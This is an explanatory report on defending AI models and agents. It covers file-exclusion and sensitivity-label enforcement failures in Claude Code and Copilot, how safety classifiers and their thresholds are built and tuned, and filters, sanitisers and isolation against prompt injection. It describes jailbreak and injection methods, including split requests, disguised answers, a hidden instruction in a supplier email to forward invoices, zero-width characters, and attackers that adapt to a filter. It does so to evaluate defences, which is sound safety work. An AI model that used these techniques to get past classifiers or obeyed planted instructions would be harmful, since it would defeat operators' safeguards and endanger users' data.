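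Finally, the software has to apply the list on every route to the source. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users forbid it to open particular files. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail*, versions before 2.1.7 could still read a forbidden file through a symbolic link, a file that points to another one. The Register found a more basic failure when it tested Claude's assurance to a user that Claude Code would refuse to read any file listed in a special ignore file. The reporters listed a file of the kind that programmers use for passwords, and Claude Code could still read it.

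### Labels on documents

Document labels let an organization decide in advance which files an AI system may process. An employee or an automatic policy marks a file, for example as "Highly Confidential". An administrator then writes a rule that bars Copilot from processing files with that label. When Copilot gathers material for an answer, it checks each item's label and leaves out the contents of any item the rule covers.

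A document's label is separate from the rule that acts on it, and companies can easily forget the rule. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even though no Copilot rule covers that label.

Checking a label takes little work, but it takes much more to label a company's documents correctly and keep the labels correct as people copy and summarise those documents. If Copilot summarised a confidential file in a new document without a label, the rule would not protect the summary. Kusenberg (2026) reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that since July 2026, files Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources.

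Rules based on labels miss files that nobody labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control, planned for January 2027, that would keep such files out of answers from Cowork, Copilot's agent, if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. This would partly solve the problem, but its effectiveness would depend on how well the software recognises sensitive material.

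Software can also attach the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat failures in *LivePI* partly to OpenClaw's code, which marked every group message as coming from the "user", the same role it gave the agent's owner. The model therefore had no reliable way to tell a stranger in the group from the owner. The code marked emails and web pages as tool results.

Even a correct label works only where the software checks it. Microsoft's rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and a change to the rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Until spring 2026, the rule also missed files stored on an employee's own computer. *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the service looked up the label by the file's cloud address, which a local file does not have. Microsoft fixed this by having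 Word, Excel and PowerPoint pass the label on directly.

The Copilot fault of January 2026, which let the assistant process confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts, was entirely a failure of enforcement. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that customers had set up both the labels and the rules correctly. The UK's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the problem. By mid-February, Microsoft had not disclosed how many others it affected.

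In its defence, Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is some comfort, but the customers had asked that Copilot not process the emails at all. Existing permissions are often a weak protection anyway. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reports that security experts worry about how much employees turn out to have permission to see.

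Encryption depends less on enforcement. In reply to a question on an event page by Perina (2026), a Microsoft employee explained that a label doesn't stop anyone from uploading a file to another company's AI tool, but the tool can't read the file if the label encrypts it. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* adds that Copilot can't read files that need a key held only by the customer. If the emails in Sent Items had needed such a key, the coding error would not have exposed them. But the encryption also blocks other services that the customer may want to use.

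An audit of a label rule compares the document's label, the rule and a record of what the AI system did. Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) tested a preview of Microsoft's rule that produced no audit records, so the only available check was to ask Copilot about a protected file and look at the answer. That check is still worth doing regularly. In a later test, Office365ITPros labelled an email about an invented "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content.

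### When a fixed rule is the right choice

A fixed rule works best when the policy itself concerns origin or format. If a company has decided that Copilot must not use outside email, the sender's domain is very nearly what the policy is about, and a model that reads the text would only add errors. Card numbers suit pattern matching because their last digit is a checksum calculated from the others, so a gate that verifies it can reject about nine in ten random strings of the right length. When an employee types a card number into Copilot, the company can block the whole prompt or use a Microsoft rule that lets Copilot answer from internal documents without sending the number to a web search.

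Fixed rules also suit decisions that someone will have to explain. An administrator can show an employee the list entry or label that kept a document out of an answer, but a classifier's score of 0.83 gives the employee little to check or dispute. Microsoft says Copilot users now get a standard notice when a company rule has restricted some content.

A word list is a reasonable choice for a category defined by meaning only if the developer can tolerate misses. The hotel can tolerate them, because a guest whose cancellation reaches the model loses only a minute before the assistant refers them to the staff. Misses are unacceptable to a developer who wants to keep out requests for ransomware, since a single one may do serious harm and the people asking have a strong reason to avoid the obvious words. A pattern gate can still remove the crudest requests with little computation, provided that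 a stronger check examines whatever it lets through.

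## Classifiers that screen inputs, and where to set their threshold

The hotel's word list missed "Something has come up and we can't make it" because the message contains none of the listed words. A classifier can catch it, because it learns from examples what cancellations have in common and gives every new message a score. The developer still has to choose the threshold, and a low one stops more cancellations but also more messages from guests who want to keep their rooms.

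### From written rules to a score

Developers start building such a classifier by writing a description of what it should and shouldn't stop. Anthropic calls this description a constitution, and calls the classifiers it trains from one Constitutional Classifiers. An example rule in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

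A language model then writes example exchanges, some that follow the rules and some that break them, each labeled harmless or harmful. The developer trains a classifier on these examples until its scores separate the two groups. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and train again.

Generated examples may not look much like real attacks, so Anthropic adds other kinds. For the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, it collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). It then repeatedly added attacks devised by automated attackers. It gave long agent tasks extra weight in the data because they make widespread abuse possible.

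Developers set the threshold last. Cunningham and colleagues chose most of their thresholds so that each classifier would refuse the highest-scoring 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Once every classifier refuses the same share of ordinary conversations, a developer can fairly compare how many attacks each one misses.

### What the classifier reads

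Classifiers differ in what they take in, and most of the difference in cost follows from that.

| Type | What it reads | Computing cost per input | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding comparison | A list of numbers that summarises the text | One pass through a small model | A few dozen examples |
| Small fine-tuned model | The text | One pass through a small language model | Rules and many labelled examples |
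| Prompted general model | The text, plus instructions for judging it | A full call to a larger model | A well-written prompt |
| Probe | The main model's activations | Almost nothing | Labelled examples and access to the main model's internals |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi used embeddings to build gates for a Japanese chat assistant that answers questions about export controls. The gates were meant to stop people from using the assistant's expensive model for unrelated questions. The researchers had only 86 on-topic questions, written by an expert, and paired them with 86 off-topic ones.

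Their simpler gate averages the embeddings of the on-topic questions into a centre $C$. It refuses a new question with embedding $q$ when the cosine similarity of the two, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, is below a threshold $T$:

$$\frac{q \cdot C}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert C\rVert} < T$$

The other gate is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the on-topic questions from the off-topic ones.

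Rzepka and colleagues then added up to five random export-control terms to the start of 336 off-topic questions, as a user might do to get past the gate. With the strongest of five embedding models, the centre method still refused at least 98.5% of the questions, however many terms they added, while the support vector machine's refusal rate fell from 98% with one term to 51% with five. The researchers conclude that the centre method is more robust, but on these questions that was true only with that model. With each of the other four, the support vector machine refused more questions at every number of added terms, and with one of them the centre method's refusal rate dropped to 9%.

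They report no false-alarm rate. All 86 on-topic questions went into the training data, and the tests measured only how many off-topic questions each gate refused, so a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. Their way of choosing $T$ is also a poor model for other gates. They picked the value with the highest accuracy on the balanced training set, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and assumes that half of all questions are off-topic.

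Embedding gates can run on a laptop, as these did, though the strongest embedding model took about ten times as long as a small one. They suit a narrow assistant whose legitimate questions resemble each other. A gate against dangerous requests usually needs a classifier that can interpret the request.

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) compared the remaining three types on one collection of harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to judge safety, caught 56% of the harmful prompts. Mistral 7B, a general model of about the same size, caught 84% when the researchers simply asked it whether each prompt was safe. A small network that read Mistral's activations at the last token of the prompt caught 87%. All three wrongly flagged only 1% or 2% of the exam questions used to check for false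 alarms.

These models are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current input classifiers perform. The comparison also favours the small network, which had trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. But Mistral did better than Llama Guard without that advantage, so a fine-tuned classifier isn't always better than a prompted one.

Mistral gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful prompts when it received them as ordinary requests, although it could recognise most of them as unsafe. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model does it.

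Another of their networks read the activations at every token. It caught 95% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 15% of the exam questions, a false-alarm rate that would make it useless for most products.

A prompted model is the easiest to change, since the developer only has to edit the instructions, but it needs a full call for every input. Probes need far less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on, and that model has to process the input first.

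### Why Anthropic's classifiers judge the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They were mainly meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of traffic. Participants in a bounty programme for breaking the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

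Later testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. Attackers split up harmful requests, as described earlier, and also got the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier given only the answer would judge it harmless.

These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests to them that people can find new ones that reduce the model's performance less.

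Their 2026 successor uses a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account. The researchers didn't need a new kind of training, because their ordinary prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

To test it, paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as good as an unguarded model's. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

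If both defences were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about a quarter of the time. Two later systems that also judge the whole exchange had 6 vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries. Adding them to the first gives 8 in 993,000, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. Judging the prompt and answer together probably helps, though the comparison is imperfect because the later systems used newer classifiers and faced somewhat different tests.

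An attack that worked on all eight questions also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks on the older defence worked on all eight, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

### Screening in two stages

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed by putting a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Its false alarms rarely bother users, because what it flags goes to the exchange classifier instead of being refused.

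In their first version, the cheap stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive stage on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost

$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, even though it is cheaper per input. Halving its cost would reduce the total to 0.27, while halving the share of traffic passed on would reduce it only to 0.38.

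The researchers then replaced the first stage with a probe, which takes almost no compute. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. The saving they report for the real system is also about eightfold.

A harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second would flag 95%, the system catches at most 95% and possibly as few as 93%. The first stage's threshold should therefore be low. In their first version, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal data.

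OpenAI also screens in two stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks the topic, such as whether the content relates to biology. The second stage judges whether the content is harmful.

#### Training a probe to follow an answer

The simple probe described earlier gives a whole prompt one score, but a probe that monitors an answer has to give a new score at every token. This creates a problem in training because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can start with the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the score for those words towards 50%, even though there is nothing wrong with them.

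Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. Call this average $\bar z_t$ at token $t$. They then weight the training error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. Take an exchange with just two scored positions, an innocent one at $-4$ and a harmful-looking one at $+2$. The innocent position gets a weight of 0.25% and the other gets 99.75%. If the exchange is harmful, training concentrates on the passage that gives it away. If it is harmless, training concentrates on correcting the false alarm, which matters because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

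In the final system, the second stage averages the raw scores of the probe (weight 0.55) and a fine-tuned classifier (weight 0.45). Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their rankings differed more than those of two separate classifiers did.

#### How the four designs compare

Cunningham and colleagues measured all four designs, including their own version of the 2025 one.

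| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Its 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the design without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had found none for the plain two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the same could happen to the final design.

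Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the table supports a smaller claim for the new design. The researchers' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new one refuses about a third less, and it refuses more than either of the designs in between. Most of the drop from 0.38% probably came from retraining the classifiers and resetting their thresholds. The new design does greatly reduce the computation needed.

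### When almost every input is harmless

Most of a gate's flags can be wrong even if it flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. This happens when the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is very low. Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and that the gate catches 95% of them. It then flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
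|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 595 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 3,895 | 2.4% |

With a base rate $b$, a catch rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $a$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + a\,(1-b)}$$

A better catch rate barely changes the share of flags that are right. If the gate with the 0.05% false-alarm rate caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the share would rise only from 16% to 17%. The base rate of harmful exchanges matters far more. With 10 per million instead of 100, only about 2% of the same gate's flags would be right. The share is therefore likely to change when a developer moves a gate from one product to another.

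A low share is a problem for a team that reviews every flag by hand, since at 2.4% they would read about 40 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. But it doesn't prove that the gate is too strict. Under the cost rule, a developer should withhold a request for working ransomware even if the chance of harm is only 0.01%, and 2.4% is far above that.

To choose a threshold, the developer should look at the inputs that changing it would add to those flagged, rather than the average over all flags. That average includes inputs with very high scores, which the gate would stop at almost any setting.

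The developer should lower the threshold only until the share of harmful exchanges among the newly flagged ones falls to the cut-off. Suppose that a lower threshold would raise the catch rate from 95% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. The gate would then stop 2 more harmful exchanges and about 3,300 more harmless ones, so about 0.06% of the added flags would be correct. That justifies the lower threshold if the cut-off is 0.01%, as it was for ransomware, but not if it is 0.5%, as it was for the stranger's email and the weaker model. Counting all the flags would make the lower threshold look justified in both cases, because 2.5% of them would be correct, which is above both cut-offs.

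### The safety margin on Claude Fable

Anthropic sets its thresholds low enough to stop many requests that are probably benign. This safety margin catches harmful requests that get low scores, and it also limits what people can do with a weak jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, that behaviour is often a harmless one that was blocked only because the threshold was low.

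Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its enlarged margin, which blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic considered this better than waiting for the classifiers to improve, which would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but put the average at less than 5% of sessions.

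That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier classifiers, which is a share of queries. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of triggering a block, independently of the others, about 5% of sessions with 50 exchanges will have at least one block. Long agent sessions will be blocked more often.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. An early outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus answered them all. Fable's safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 questions in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but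 since all 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, the true block rate for such questions was very probably above 80%.

The blocks also distorted measurements of the model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56% when blocked questions counted as failures.

#### A stricter gate in July

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier against this technique and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests in routine coding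 and debugging.

This looks like a poor tradeoff if judged only by the harm prevented. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Attackers therefore gained almost nothing new from the bypass, while the additional false alarms affected ordinary programmers. Anthropic had another reason to act, since it developed the classifier with the government while the model was offline.

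#### Fewer blocks from August to November

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the first large reduction in false alarms, announced on 7 August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out benign uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to another model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results, among others, should now get through more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

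Users had been complaining for weeks. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) mentions sessions that stopped mid-task and quotes an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after the change.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions in biology and medicine, and roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure probably refers to the August reduction, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new version.

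Anthropic had also changed the rules for Fable 5.1, so the cybersecurity figure doesn't necessarily contradict its decision to widen the margin. The model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still not in compiled programs, where the search is more often part of an attack. Anthropic also reduced false alarms on plainly defensive work such as fixing known flaws, though the classifiers still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

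The next reduction came with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two fields account for nearly all blocks, these figures imply that about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity.

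In biology, an 85% cut followed by a 40% cut leaves about 9% of the blocks that Fable 5 had at launch, but this is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different tests. Anthropic hasn't given an updated share of blocked sessions with any of these reductions, so users can't tell from them how often to expect a block now.

### What Anthropic and outside testers published about misses

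A developer can reduce blocks by raising the threshold, training a more accurate classifier, or narrowing the rules. Raising the threshold on the same classifier lets more harmful requests through, while a more accurate classifier can both block fewer harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic says the August classifier draws finer distinctions, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the harmful side. Miss rates from before and after the change would show how the 85% cut in biology blocks affected the number of harmful requests that get through, but Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

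More evidence comes from cybersecurity, where the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reports that within a few hours the testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, they could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row as an agent, but they never completed a full long task. They warned that their testing time was short and that the hours they needed don't show how Fable compares with other models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic disputed it.

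Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests and reports that they "fully saturate" it, meaning the set is now too easy to reveal any remaining weakness. A later version could get somewhat worse at catching new attacks and still score as well on this test.

Anthropic's automated attacker is a harder test. It gets up to 400 calls per attempt, learns when a request is blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. This is the best published evidence that cybersecurity blocks fell between those versions without many more misses.

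Outside testers also had little success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs tested it for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, though in four sessions it got one with the help of a second, weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on two, both dual-use. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is a good result, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%, which would be a serious weakness against an attacker who can keep trying.

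Pogorelec reports Anthropic's assurance that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but gives no figure for misses. Anthropic could check this by running the automated attacker against both versions' classifiers on the same tasks, and could publish the two success rates beside the 55% reduction in blocks.

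## Screening, cleaning and isolating what an agent fetches

When an agent fetches a suspect email or web page for an innocent user, a developer can drop the whole item, remove the suspect part and pass on the rest (sanitisation), or have a different model read it so that the model choosing actions never sees it (isolation).

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to put a supplier's next delivery in the calendar. The supplier's latest email says the delivery will arrive on Thursday, but someone who broke into the supplier's account has added a line to it telling AI assistants to forward the shop's invoices to an outside address.

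If a gate drops the email, the invoices are safe but the owner gets no calendar entry, and an agent that loses many emails this way will fail at much of its work. A sanitiser would delete only the line, so the agent would still book the delivery. Both work only if a check recognises the line as an attack. If the check misses it, the agent reads the line and has the tools to obey it.

Isolation keeps fetched text away from the model that can act, so it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Suppose an agent has to add a date from an email to a calendar, and an attacker has planted a line in the email telling the agent to forward messages. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only a date. Ordinary software then enters the date in the calendar on the acting model's instructions. The acting model never reads the planted line, so the line can't make it forward anything.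 At worst, the attacker gets the second model to return the wrong date.

### What a gate adds to cleaning

Many assistants answer questions by searching a collection of pages and adding the best matches to the model's context. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, tested gates on such passages. They turned Reddit threads into 1,000 questions, each with a matching forum page, and made a version of every page with a planted instruction. The instructions were harmless, such as promoting a product or answering in another language, and software could check whether the model had obeyed. Some were in plain sight, while others were where human readers don't normally look, such as in hidden text or an image's description.

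For each question, a search picked five passages, and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered from them. The search found the planted page for 986 of the questions, and the attack success rates are based only on those 986.

| Defence | Attack success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in the passages | 27.9% | None |
| Cleaning and a prompt that asks for citations | 13.6% | Not measured |
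| Gate alone, threshold 0.5 | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| Gate alone, threshold 0.35 | 10.2% | 27.4% |
| Cleaning, citations and gate, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Cleaning, citations and gate, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Cleaning, citations and a large language model as the gate | 0.4% | 18.3% |

The cleaning software removed invisible characters and hidden parts of the page, and converted unusual characters to standard ones. The citation prompt, which asked the model to cite a source for every sentence, didn't help. With cleaning but no citation prompt, attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time.

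The gate runs on Kev-4B, a decision model, meaning that it scores the possible answers to set questions about a text and doesn't write text. Kev scores whether a passage gives instructions to an AI and whether it is filler or written to mislead. The gate drops the passage if either score is too high. The thresholds in the table apply to the score for instructions.

The false-alarm rates were measured on harmless pages that contain instructions for human readers, which are easy to mistake for attacks. The gate dropped 4 of 186 such pages at the higher threshold and about 51 at the lower one. It probably drops a smaller share of ordinary pages. On questions with no attack, about 86% of answers addressed the question, with or without the gate.

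Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 prevents 2.8 more successful attacks per 100 hostile pages, but drops about 25 more of every 100 harmless pages of this difficult kind. If a successful attack does 10,000 times as much harm as losing a harmless page, the lower threshold reduces total harm when more than about one page in 1,100 is hostile. If ordinary pages cause fewer false alarms, it reduces total harm even when hostile pages are somewhat rarer than that.

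The average of 5.7% obscures how often the most worrying attack, visible instructions, succeeds. Cleaning stopped nearly all the attacks in hidden text, but visible instructions still worked 42% of the time, and the gate at threshold 0.5 reduced that only to 25%. An attacker who learns this will use visible instructions, so for this model and threshold, 25% is a better value for $m$ in the cost rule than 5.7%.

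Cleaning made one kind of attack more successful. Some of the planted instructions contained invisible zero-width characters. These garbled the instruction for the answering model too, and the attack worked on only 1 of 109 pages. After the software removed the characters, the model could read the instruction, and the attack worked on 35 of the 109 pages (32%). Adding the gate at a threshold of 0.5 reduced the rate to 7%. A developer who removes invisible characters should therefore also check the page for instructions. Kev detected instructions better in the page's original code than in the plain text.

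#### Larger models as judges and as targets

Llama 3.3 70B was a much more accurate gate than Kev (last row of the table). It costs about 15 cents per 1,000 passages, ten times as much as Kev, and takes 1.15 seconds per passage, compared with 0.076 for Kev. Ghadamyari and Habibi think a model that writes text is probably the wrong tool for a decision that should be cheap and adjustable.

That makes sense for a search product with millions of users. But a developer willing to run Kev at 0.35 should consider the larger model instead, because it had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. For five passages, the extra cost is less than a tenth of a cent, which is very little for an agent that can send money. However, the judge repeated the planted marker text in 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages, so attackers may be able to influence the judge as well.

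Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the small model as the answering model. Attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time without cleaning or a gate, about twice the small model's rate, and 21.7% with cleaning and citations. The larger model is presumably better at following instructions, including planted ones. Both models date from 2024, and the recent models described earlier resist injections far better, so these rates are a poor guide to how a new model would do. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a larger model has a lower $m$.

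Ghadamyari and Habibi also tested an attacker that could see Kev's scores and had up to eight attempts to rewrite the instructions on each of 200 pages. Every rewritten page scored below 0.35, but the attacks succeeded only 3.5% of the time, because instructions that no longer addressed an AI mostly stopped working. This is encouraging, although a 2024 model with eight attempts per page is a fairly weak attacker.

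#### Screening before the search picks its top ten

A second test used misleading pages instead of planted instructions. Each of 200 questions had ten genuine passages and twenty clickbait passages written by a language model. Without a gate, 92% of the top ten passages were clickbait and 28% of the answers were correct, compared with 84% when the collection contained only genuine passages.

A gate that screened only the top ten passages removed nearly all the clickbait, but it left the answering model an average of 0.8 passages per question, so accuracy fell to 23%, lower than with no gate. When the gate screened all thirty candidates before the search picked its ten, the genuine passages moved up and accuracy was 83%.

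This takes thirty checks per question instead of ten, which costs about 45 cents per thousand questions at Kev's price. An agent searching the open web can't screen every page, but it can fetch thirty results when it needs ten.

### Sanitisers that rewrite the text

Cleaning by format does not remove visible instructions, because their format is ordinary. A sanitiser that checks the meaning of the text can remove them too.

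Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to copy a text while leaving out any planted instructions. The filter also reads the user's request, because many commands in ordinary text are harmless, such as those in an email titled "TODOs for the week". An early version that didn't read the request stopped every attack in the researchers' agent test but also deleted many harmless commands.

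The training data came from 19,000 pairs of a task and a text. From each pair, the researchers made one example with a clean text, which the filter had to copy unchanged, and three with an instruction from another pair inserted somewhere in the text. They also cut some texts short, because early versions of the filter tended to delete an instruction and then make up a continuation. From the shortened texts, the filter learned to stop where the original stopped.

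In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) took the opposite approach and picked out what the agent needs. When the agent decides to call a tool, its model specifies what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, so an age might have to be a number from 0 to 120. The model then extracts only that data from the result. If the agent needs a phone number from a contact record, an instruction in the comments field never reaches the agent.

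Extraction doesn't help much when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second step, which gives the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model gets the text again with instructions to remove the words that caused the call.

Both teams used AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent does 97 everyday tasks with simulated email, travel, banking and Slack tools. Attackers plant instructions in what the tools return. The table reports results for the attack that worked best on each undefended agent, and task success when there was no attack.

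| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Task success, undefended | Task success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0.0% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Parsing and second step | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Parsing and second step | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Parsing and second step | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

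Yu and colleagues describe their method's usefulness under attack as competitive, but even without an attack, it cut the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed by nearly half. Most of that drop seems to come from the second step. In another version, Qwen3-32B only extracted data and could read the whole conversation. It completed 72% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded about 0.9% of the time, averaged over three kinds of attack. For that model, the simpler version looks like the better choice unless a successful attack would be extremely harmful.

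DataFilter appears to give nearly complete protection against weaker attacks, but it stops few attacks from a strong attacker that adapts to it. It adds only about 4% to the running cost and response time of an agent based on GPT-5.1, and it resisted attacks that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand to trick the filter. They then used a language model, informed of the defence, to repeatedly improve the injections. The attack success rate was 83%, compared with 100% for the undefended agent. Some of the successful injections were presented as a necessary step of the user's task.

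The 0.0% in the table is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The parsing results are limited in the same way, because Yu and colleagues tested only three fixed styles of attack.

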